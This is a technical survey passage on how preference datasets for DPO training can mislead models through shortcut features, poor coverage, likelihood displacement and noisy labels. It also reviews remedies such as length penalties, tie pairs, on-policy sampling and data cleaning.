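In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified model in which a response's log-probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. They found that shortcut features generally keep some weight after training. These features can gain weight directly, by being more common among chosen responses, or indirectly, by occurring together with quality. If correct answers tend to be long, length can gain some of the weight that should go to correctness.

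These two effects can cancel. If the labels depended only on quality and the policy could measure quality perfectly, the best fit would give length no weight. If an AI judge favours long answers, the labels also depend on length. If responses are labelled by model size, the labels don't depend on quality at all, only on which model wrote the response.

More pairs from the same source make the estimate of each weight more precise, but it still converges to the wrong value. The model then makes more mistakes when the shortcut is no longer correlated with quality. Moya and colleagues trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as lobby size were only correlated with quality in the training data. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time when this correlation held, 74% when the team suppressed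 it and 64% when they reversed it.

### How much a fixed pair of models reveals

Curci and colleagues derived how well a single feature predicts the label when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that contain bullet points. A classifier looks only for bullet points, picks the response that has them, and guesses when both or neither do. If the models write independently and $p_c$ is the larger share, its accuracy is

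$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

(If $p_r$ is larger, the classifier picks the response without bullet points.) Suppose 70% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected responses have bullet points. Only the chosen response has them in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, and the classifier gets these right. Only the rejected response has them in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and it gets these wrong. It guesses on the other 42% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 70% regardless of the dataset's size.

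The bias can be larger within one kind of task than over the whole dataset. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems, where the chosen model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the rejected model in 10%, and the other half are letters, where these shares are reversed. Over the whole dataset, both models use bullet points in half their responses, so bullet points don't appear to predict the label. Within each half, however, whether a response uses bullet points predicts its label 90% of the time. The policy takes the prompt as input, so it can learn a different shortcut for each task.

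Drawing the two models from a pool weakens the shortcut, because the gaps then partly cancel. Three equally common pairs of models with gaps of +0.4, −0.3 and +0.2 have an average gap of 0.1, which lowers the accuracy to 55%. This works only if the models vary within each kind of task. Pooling also can't remove a difference that generally separates strong models from weak ones. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, length will predict the label in any pool.

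Judging each pair separately also helps. When Huang and Goyal used a reward model to label pairs of Gemma and Mistral responses, it preferred Gemma's about 70% of the time. If a feature doesn't affect the reward model's choice, the gap between chosen and rejected responses shrinks to 40% of its former size (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4), so the bullet points in the example above would predict the label 58% of the time instead of 70%. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 22.2% on GSM8K after training on these labels, compared with 18.6% when Gemma's response was always the chosen one. Some of that improvement may come from having fewer wrong labels.

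### What single pairs did to training

The preference data for OLMo2-1B has responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. Curci and colleagues kept its prompts, generated new responses with two models from one family, and labelled them by model size. They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT and six finished chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: three Qwen models, Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Aya-23-8B.

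With Qwen3-4B's responses labeled as better than Qwen3-0.6B's, all six chat models did worse than with the original data, and three did worse than before training. The team also tried four other pairs of generators on four of the chat models, and all five pairs on OLMo2-1B-SFT. The table gives the average change in points across seven benchmarks for the four chat models and four benchmarks for OLMo2-1B-SFT.

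| Source of responses | Chosen is longer | Four chat models | OLMo2-1B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, many models | 55% | +2.54 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.13 | +0.67 |
| Gemma2 27B over 9B | 87% | +0.52 | −0.53 |
| OLMo2 7B over 1B | 48% | +0.46 | −0.88 |
| OLMo2 32B over 1B | 44% | +0.95 | −0.44 |

For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the five single pairs average −0.14, compared with +4.80 for the original data. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo2 pairs did poorly even though their chosen responses didn't tend to be longer.

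Training looked more successful with single pairs. The share of pairs that the policy ordered correctly was about 27 points higher than with the original data, and the margins were larger. But the benchmark scores stayed flat, which suggests that the policy was learning a shortcut. If the pairs had been easy to order because of a wide gap in real quality, the scores should have risen too.

To look for cues that give the label away, the team trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the marker before the final answer. They left out length. The classifier scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo2 pairs, and 100% of the time for a pair picked as an extreme case. So formatting does give these labels away in maths. It is less certain that formatting caused the poor results,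 because the team didn't remove it and train again, which they considered impractical for a large, mixed dataset.

They tested the idea indirectly by adding generators. Mixing seven of the same models raised the average gain of the four chat models from 0.42 to 0.65 points. A different set of nine models, sorted into three tiers by benchmark scores, raised it to 1.01. That closes just over a quarter of the distance to the original data, and Mistral-7B didn't benefit. The nine models may also have had wider quality gaps, so diversity may not explain the whole improvement. The chosen response always came from the higher tier, so any feature that distinguishes strong models from weak ones remains in the data.

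### Why single pairs worked before

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose Qwen 2.5 pairs worked as well as judged data from much stronger models. The same kind of pairs also worked beyond Tülu 3, raising the average score of OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own preference data.

In the Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition can only help a policy. Curci and colleagues discarded every response that hit the limit, which would have removed most of these failures. Their Qwen3 pairs had a strong bias towards longer chosen responses.

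Geng and colleagues also trained larger SFT models on about 265,000 pairs, while Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models on up to 128,000. Single-pair data often damaged the policy at learning rates that suited the original data, so Curci and colleagues also tried rates as low as a hundredth of the highest. A policy hardly changes at such low rates, which may be why so many of the gains are close to zero.

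The choice of benchmarks explains less. Geng and colleagues included AlpacaEval, where a 23.9-point rise accounts for about a third of their average gain on Tülu 3, but they also found large gains in maths and instruction-following.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. My guess is length and model size, but running a formatting classifier on the Qwen 2.5 data would be more informative. If shortcuts explain the disagreement, the classifier should do much worse on that data.

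### Longer chosen responses, longer outputs

A small length bias in preference data can make a model's answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues measured this bias in two human-labelled datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In HH-RLHF, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the policy's answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data. Lower values of beta produced longer answers.

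DPO can make the policy's responses longer than its training examples, just as it made the policy overuse bold headings. Long responses also tend to produce larger log-ratios, which adds to the problem. AI judges that rate long answers higher can make the bias worse. When Geng and colleagues replaced their labels based on model size with GPT-4o's, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer.

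The simplest remedy is to drop pairs with very different lengths, as the LLM-jp team did. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) describes keeping only pairs with length ratios from 0.6 to 1.5. This limits how much the lengths differ but not which response is longer. If every remaining chosen response is 20% longer than the rejected one, length still predicts every label. It is safer to balance the data so that the rejected response is longer as often as the chosen one, and by similar amounts.

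Park and colleagues changed the loss instead. They subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward, which turns the DPO loss into

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, a chosen response that is 50 tokens longer adds 0.5 inside the brackets. The pair's starting weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38, because its length already accounts for part of the preference. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. At a given length of answer, the penalised policies had win rates up to almost 20% higher on HH-RLHF and 15% higher on the summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

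Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length, as in the Apertus recipe, removes this advantage of long responses. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) has a similar aim but compares equal numbers of sampled tokens from the two responses. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a modified loss that shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance. These methods don't change which responses are labelled as chosen, so a policy can still learn to favour long answers. Curci and colleagues used the length-normalised loss throughout, but their single pairs still did badly.

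Another method, described by Liu and colleagues, adds explicit length instructions to existing prompts before DPO. The policy can then learn to write long or short responses as the prompt requires, which a blanket length penalty can't teach.

### Pairs that teach the policy to ignore style

A developer can also add pairs in which the shortcut is useless. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues call these ties: two responses of equal quality that differ in surface features, with the label assigned at random. Half of these labels favour the longer response and half the shorter one, so any weight on length raises the loss. If a fraction $a$ of the pairs are ordinary ones, their theory gives an upper limit on how much of the shortcut's weight remains:

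$$\frac{a\,\lambda}{a\,\lambda + (1-a)\,s}$$

where $\lambda$ and $s$ measure how widely the surface features differ within the ordinary pairs and within the ties. With one tie for every three ordinary pairs, at most 75% of the weight remains if the two spreads are equal, and 37.5% if the ties differ five times as much. In the hotel test, ties raised accuracy under the reversed pattern from 64% to 87% and left accuracy under the original pattern unchanged.

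Unlike the hotels, real responses don't come with a known measure of quality. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a tie by restyling a chosen response and pairing it with the original. To save computation, it first trains a policy on the ordinary data, then keeps only the ties to which that policy gives the largest margins in either direction, because a tie with a margin near zero has nothing to correct. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes finding ties automatically by checking whether two responses state the same fact. The first method can go wrong if the restyled response is clearer than the original, and the second if two responses that agree on the fact differ in some other way that matters.

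### Measuring wanted against unwanted differences

Huang and Goyal propose a score for how much of the difference between two responses is worth learning. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator measures the wanted difference using the two responses' scores from a reward model, $r_c$ and $r_r$. The denominator measures the total difference using $e$, the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p$, the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If the reward scores differ by 0.04, the numerator is about 0.01. With 400 edits and a log-probability gap of 99, DCRM is 0.00002. With 150 edits and a gap of 49, it rises to 0.00005 because the same improvement takes fewer changes.

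Across the paper's training runs, a dataset's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. DCRM's correlation with the gain was 0.49 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, and only 0.20 on MT-Bench.

They also used DCRM to choose pairs from responses they had already sampled. The table compares this with choosing the pair with the largest reward difference. The scores are length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates, judged by GPT-4o-mini.

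| Policy | Source of responses | Largest reward difference | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | the policy | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | the policy | 22.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B | 19.4 | 21.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 21.7 | 24.5 |

The gains are modest but require no new responses. When the team ignored the reward and picked the two most similar responses, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 14.8 instead of 22.4, so similarity alone isn't enough. The exact formula seems less important, since dropping the edit distance raised the score from 22.4 to 24.0.

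DCRM can miss shortcuts because it is computed on one pair at a time. Ten bullet markers add only about ten to a pair's edit distance, even if they appear in every chosen response in the dataset. If the reward model scores responses with bullet points higher, DCRM counts the bullets as a wanted difference.

### A test for surface cues

A developer can check a whole dataset for shortcuts before training on it:

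1. For each response, compute features that reveal nothing about its content, such as length and the numbers of bullet points, headings, bold phrases, emojis and mathematical symbols.
2. Subtract one response's features from the other's, in random order, and train a logistic regression to predict which of the two is the chosen one.
3. Measure its accuracy on pairs it hasn't seen. All pairs that share a prompt should be on the same side of the split.
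4. Repeat this for each kind of task, because opposite biases can cancel in the total.

An accuracy of 50% means that this classifier can't predict the label from these features. With 2,500 test pairs the standard error is one percentage point, so 60% is a concern but 51% isn't. High accuracy doesn't prove that the labels are bad, since longer answers to a difficult question may be more complete. The developer can use the classifier's weights to decide which features to examine, then rebalance the pairs or add ties and run the test again.

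Human labels need this test too. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports a similar audit of EmoPrefer, in which people compared descriptions of emotions. The audit found almost no signal left once style was removed. It also looked separately at pairs where people preferred the response from the model that usually loses. A predictor based only on which model's style usually wins gets all of these pairs wrong, so they are useful for checking whether a reward model has learned anything else.

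## Matching the data to the model being trained

A preference pair can do little to improve a policy that would never have written either response, even if one response is clearly better and the pair has no shortcut features. For example, a model that always answers in English has little to gain from learning that one Latin answer is better than another.

*P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with models that take images as input, goes further and argues that DPO can hardly learn from such pairs. Its argument is that if the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability, the log-ratio becomes huge and the pair's gradient weight falls to zero. That can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half however unlikely its responses are.

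Later in training, a pair can almost stop contributing while its chosen response is still very unlikely. Suppose the chosen response starts with a log-probability of −600, and training raises it to −550 while the rejected response stays where it was. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 5 and the weight has dropped to 0.007, but the chosen response's probability of $e^{-550}$ is still practically zero. Any gain for the policy therefore comes from general habits that carry over to responses it does write. This carry-over can be large, since Tülu 3 improved when trained on data that came mostly from other models.

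### What coverage means

Coverage describes how far the responses in the data include those the policy could come to produce. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be how often response $y$ appears in the data for prompt $x$. The data covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C$$

A small $C$ means that the data contains a fair amount of whatever the policy often writes. If the policy writes something that never appears in the data, $C$ is infinite.

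Take a prompt with three possible answers. The reference model gives the excellent one 20% of the time and the fair and poor ones 40% each. The data compares only fair with poor, and fair wins 73% of the time. With beta at 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy makes fair answers 2.7 times as likely as poor ones. All three of these policies do that:

| Policy | Excellent | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
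| A | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

They have the same loss, and it wouldn't change if the missing answer were dangerous instead of excellent. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a policy that minimises the DPO loss can behave in any way on responses outside the data. If the excellent answer made up 1% of the data, the loss would have a single best policy, but $C$ could still be as high as 100, and the developer would need many pairs to estimate that answer's probability accurately.

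### Why DPO needs broader coverage than reinforcement learning

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compared how much coverage the two routes need. They assumed that the data comes from the reference model and that both methods learn the true reward with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the responses in the data. The shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most of the order of

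$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, because it has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model rather than for every possible policy.

They also showed that DPO can fail completely without global coverage. Suppose the reference model writes only two of three possible responses, and DPO underestimates the reward of both by just 0.01. With beta at 0.1, this multiplies their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, which the reference model never writes and nobody has judged.

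Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy, so the third response would turn up during training and incur a large KL penalty. DPO, by contrast, applies its penalty only to responses in the data.

The bounds indicate the direction of an effect but not its size. A language model gives every response some probability, but that probability is often as small as $e^{-600}$, which makes the global constant so large that DPO should hardly ever work. The theory also assumes that a policy could do anything outside the data, which leaves out the policy's existing tendencies.

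A practical test supports the idea better. In hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), Song and colleagues added fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy to DPO, only to measure and penalise the policy's drift from the reference model. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 28.4 to 30.7. So part of the benefit of on-policy samples doesn't depend on labelling them.

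### Why each new batch can teach more

Later theory treats coverage as changing during training. In on-policy DPO, the first batch moves the policy somewhat closer to the ideal one. The improved policy then writes more of the responses the ideal policy would, so comparisons between them are more informative and the next update is more accurate.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that on-policy sampling can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, on-policy DPO needs a number proportional to $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$, while any method limited to samples from the starting policy needs at least $C/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, the factor multiplying $C$ is about 5 for on-policy DPO and 10,000 for the other methods.

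The result requires batches large enough for the first update to help, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. An AI judge with a consistent bias breaks the second condition, and the policy would then converge quickly on the wrong target. The paper also describes a way to choose the most informative responses by statistical design, which in theory needs only two rounds regardless of the initial coverage. Sampling from the policy helps because it is a convenient way to get informative data.

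In a simplified model where each response is a single number, Kim, Bai and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one response is the best of several. Best-of-N sampling gave a stronger training signal when the policy was far from the target, but its advantage was less clear when the policy was close.

### Whether a missing response can gain probability

Pan and colleagues proved that if a good response never appears in the data, a step of DPO leaves its probability unchanged. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. Real models violate this assumption, so the theorem may not hold for them.

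Training on preference pairs can raise the probability of responses that appear in no pair, because probabilities must sum to one. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 10%, the rejected one 40%, and all others together 50%. If a training step multiplies the first by 1.1 and divides the second by 1.1, they become 11% and 36.4%, and the total falls to 97.4%. Rescaling the total to 100% raises the others to 51.4%. Song and colleagues simulated 500 unrelated responses, only half of which appeared in the data, and found that DPO raised the average probability of the half that did not.

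Responses also share the model's parameters, which matters more. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained a language model for one step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, as the theorem predicts, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became more likely.

Shared parameters can let a policy find good responses that the data lacks. Suppose a rude, a fairly polite and a very polite reply to a complaint differ only in politeness, and the data compares only the first two. A policy that learns "more polite is better" will also give the very polite reply a higher probability. Song and colleagues found this effect in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, where DPO raised the probability of the best response even though it wasn't in the data. The bold-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the same effect in a real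 model, which reached 81 headings, far more than any training example had.

The theorem therefore poorly predicts what a language model will do. Pan and colleagues' practical advice from it still holds: include good responses in the data. Without them, the developer has to hope that the policy extrapolates in the right direction.

### When both responses become less likely

Preference training sometimes extrapolates in the wrong direction, making the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one and other responses more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this effect, which they call likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

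The first experiment used the simplest case available, a single prompt with one-word answers. Each row of this table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
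| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The last case is harmless because the words that gained mean the same as the chosen word. In the first two cases, the chosen and rejected words have similar meanings, and words with the opposite meaning gained.

This happens because of how a model picks words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers (a vector) and has another vector for each word. A word scores highly when its vector points in a similar direction to the text's vector. DPO moves the text's vector along the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected words. When these words are similar, the shared part of their vectors cancels, and the difference can point in a direction quite unlike either one.

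In a simplified example, each word is represented by one number, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Training the policy to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes in the positive direction, because "No" is 1 higher. A push of 0.5 changes each word's score by half its number, so "Never" loses 1.5, "No" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1. "No" now beats "Never" by more, as the label requires, but the policy has actually learned to be less negative.

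For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity inside the model with a score they call CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity):

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{c}_k,\ \sum_k h^{r}_k\Big\rangle - \Big\lVert \sum_k h^{c}_k\Big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^c_k$ and $h^r_k$ are the vectors from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If the chosen response's vectors add up to (3, 1) and the rejected response's to (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If the rejected response's vectors instead add up to (1, −2), the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A higher score means the two responses are more similar.

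The score predicted displacement well. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses' probability fell more in groups of pairs with higher scores, and it rose in the group with the lowest scores. The number of edits between the two responses barely predicted displacement.

#### How training to refuse led to fewer refusals

The most worrying result is that training on pairs that favored refusing unsafe prompts made models refuse less often. The team sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and an AI judge marked refusals as better than answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the winner. After training on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

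For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Training made both refusals less likely, as it had with "No" and "Never".

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more caused refusals to drop again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, also helped, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

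Throwing away at least 85% of the data is wasteful. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so a developer working on refusals could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only those pairs. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat, since DPO usually improves models there.

The safety result also shows a risk of on-policy data, because the pairs that reduced refusals came from the models being trained. Training instead on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models made the chosen responses more likely and didn't reduce refusals. A well-trained model's samples resemble each other, which makes displacement more likely.

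This can be consistent with the evidence that small, controlled revisions make good pairs. The difference that matters here is in the model's internal representations, not the number of edits, and correcting one fact may change those representations considerably. Displacement would also explain why the revisions by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues worked much better with APO-zero, which rewards the chosen response's own probability, than with DPO.

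### The policy's own responses or another model's

Most of the direct comparisons favour on-policy data. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues examined the effects of preference data, training losses and on-policy sampling. According to Song and colleagues, they concluded that the best approach combines on-policy sampling with a loss that contrasts two responses. Huang and Goyal later found that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat did better with its own responses than with Mistral-7B's.

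Pan and colleagues tested how much a small amount of on-policy data adds. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the SFT version of Tülu 3 wrote eight responses and a reward model picked the best. The team paired that response with the existing chosen response and used whichever scored higher as the chosen one. (That is the procedure in their appendix. Their main text describes the new responses only as rejected ones.)

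| Existing chosen responses | On-policy share | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0% | 34.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 |
| Good | 10% | 39.4 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| Good | 20% | 39.2 | 81.9 | 56.4 |
| Poor | 0% | 25.8 | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Poor | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Poor | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 56.2 |

Replacing a tenth of the pairs with on-policy ones added 4.9 points on AlpacaEval when the chosen responses were good and 1.9 when they were poor. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies good data and can't make up for bad data. But a small gain is unsurprising when 90% of the pairs are still poor. The new pairs also compare two fairly good responses, so the gain may come partly from harder comparisons. Doubling the share to 20% added nothing, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points when the chosen responses were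 good.

*CroCo* (2026) compares training multilingual language models on their own responses with training them on another model's. Training EuroLLM-9B on responses from Aya-3B improved it by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, while training on its own responses did better in 10 of 14 settings. Aya-3B is a much smaller model, so its responses may have been worse, and the paper goes too far in attributing the difference to which model wrote them and not to their quality.

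The best evidence on when on-policy data helps comes from *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three models for one or two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the current policy's own. The same reward model labelled both sets of responses. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT) | Phi-2 |
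|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy twice | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy twice | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama did better with its own responses in every case. Zephyr did better with other models' responses in the first round. After that round, training on its own responses added 12.5 points, while a second round on other models' responses added 3. Phi-2 hardly learned from either, and most of the differences between its results are probably too small to mean much.

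Coverage explains this pattern fairly well. A weak model's samples contain few good responses, so no judge can teach it to produce them by comparing those samples. Once training on other models' responses has improved the model, its own samples show which faults remain. Sun and colleagues describe these as two stages, and find that variety in the data matters more in the first and quality matters more in the second.

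Zephyr and Phi-2 date from 2023. Current SFT models are usually trained on much better example responses, so many may be ready for on-policy data straight away. The gain that Pan and colleagues found came directly after SFT. A developer can check a model's readiness with little effort by having the same judge score the policy's samples and the off-policy responses. If the policy's best samples are clearly worse, training should start with the off-policy responses.

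### Training in rounds

Iterative DPO works like the online DPO used for Apertus, except that the policy generates a whole dataset of responses before each round of training instead of a batch at a time. The trained policy then generates the next dataset and usually also becomes the new reference model. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes one such round for a model that carries out long research tasks. The SFT model attempted each task several times, and the team paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst. After the team dropped pairs with tied scores, about 21,000 pairs remained.

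Self-play fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, always uses responses from the SFT data as the chosen ones and the policy's own samples as the rejected ones. It needs no judge, but as the policy comes to resemble the SFT data, the chosen and rejected responses become indistinguishable and the training signal disappears. The method is also close to the version of online DPO with fixed chosen responses, which Pan and colleagues found to be nearly the same as SFT.

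In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced the same year, the policy writes new prompts, answers each one several times, and judges its own answers. DPO then trains it on the best and worst answers to each prompt, and the updated policy writes and judges the next batch. The hope is that the model becomes a better judge as it becomes a better writer.

The first few on-policy rounds usually help. Llama's score in the table above rose by about 10 points in each of two rounds. Kim, Bai and colleagues ran two rounds in which a reward model picked the best of the policy's samples as the new chosen response. Each round's policy beat the previous one in only 52–53% of comparisons, but the second round's policy beat ordinary DPO in 58.6%.

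Further rounds can also reduce variety. Each new reference model already contains the preferences from earlier rounds, so those preferences build up. If every round reaches its optimum with the same rewards $r$, the policy after $t$ rounds is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

which is what a single round would produce with beta divided by $t$. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the judge scores one of them 0.1 higher. With beta at 0.1, the policy gives that answer 73% of the time after one round, 95% after three and over 99% after five. Real runs stop short of the optimum, so the change is slower, but it goes the same way. In the simplified model of Kim, Bai and colleagues, the variance of the policy's responses shrinks by exactly the same factor as its average distance from the target. That does no harm when there is one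 right answer, but it does when users want a choice of stories.

The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so a slight preference for long answers, repeated over five rounds, becomes a strong one. Llama's answers became 29% longer over two on-policy rounds, but 10% shorter over two rounds of training on UltraFeedback's responses. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since the length-adjusted score also rose.

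Self-rewarding training is more exposed to this than the other methods, because the judge shares the policy's blind spots and changes along with it. If the model has learned a false claim, it will generate the claim, score it highly and train on it. Kim, Yun and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's verdicts can lead to overfitting or degeneracy, even though on-policy DPO improved steadily in their experiments.

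Keeping the original reference model in every round stops preferences from building up in this way, but also limits how far the policy can improve. In the example with two equally good answers, the split would stay at 73% to 27%. A developer who resets the reference model should use a different judge to compare each new policy with the first one, and track the length and variety of the policies' answers, so that the decision to run another round doesn't depend only on a rising score from the training judge.

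## Finding and cleaning bad pairs

Even a dataset that suits the policy contains pairs that teach it nothing or teach it the wrong thing. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. A developer who finds such pairs can remove them or flip their labels, and whether cleaning helps at all can depend on which they choose.

### What can be wrong with a pair

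| Fault | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped label | The chosen response gets a sum wrong and the rejected one gets it right | A judge or reward model scores the rejected response higher |
| Near-tie | Two correct answers in different words | The scores are almost equal, or several judges split |
| Both responses bad | Both explain how to hurt someone | Both get low scores on an absolute scale |
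| Unusable prompt | A request for product descriptions with no product data | A model grades or tags the prompt |
| Duplicate | Two public datasets contain the same pair | Text matching |

Comparing two responses can't reveal that both are bad, because it only shows which is better. Near-ties may be worth keeping, since a close pair that a careful judge can decide may improve the policy more than an easy one. Text matching can also miss bad pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* counts two records as duplicates only if they have the same conversation, chosen response and rejected response. This rule would miss a copy with the label reversed, even though one of the two labels must be wrong.

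Some preference labels are neither right nor wrong. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the version of UltraFeedback common in DPO training reduces its four ratings to a single winner. When the more helpful response is also less safe, the label reflects a choice between helpfulness and safety. A detector may flag such a label only because it weights the two differently.

### A scoring bug in UltraFeedback

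Errors can also occur after labelling. Besides its ratings, UltraFeedback has a written critique of each response with an overall score. In 2023, Argilla, which makes tools for labelling data, sorted the chosen responses by this score and read the ones at the top. Many were poor and had highly negative critiques. The bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), explains that responses with the lowest score, 1 or less, had ended up with a high one, such as 10. The worst response to a prompt could therefore become the chosen one. The pairs used to train Zephyr-7B, a popular open chat model, had the same mismatch.

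Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average ratings instead. According to the model card that dvilasuero posted, this changed the chosen response in about half the cases, and a 7B model trained on the new pairs beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval. The bug probably doesn't account for all the changes, because ratings and critique scores can disagree for other reasons. Looking at the extremes of the data was enough to find the bug.

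Other labels are based on an assumption. In a guide to its cleaning software, Argilla works through a dataset in which the response from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 is always labeled as the better one.

### How the detectors work

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) introduces PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 ways to clean preference data. The methods combine five kinds of detector with different rules for handling flagged pairs.

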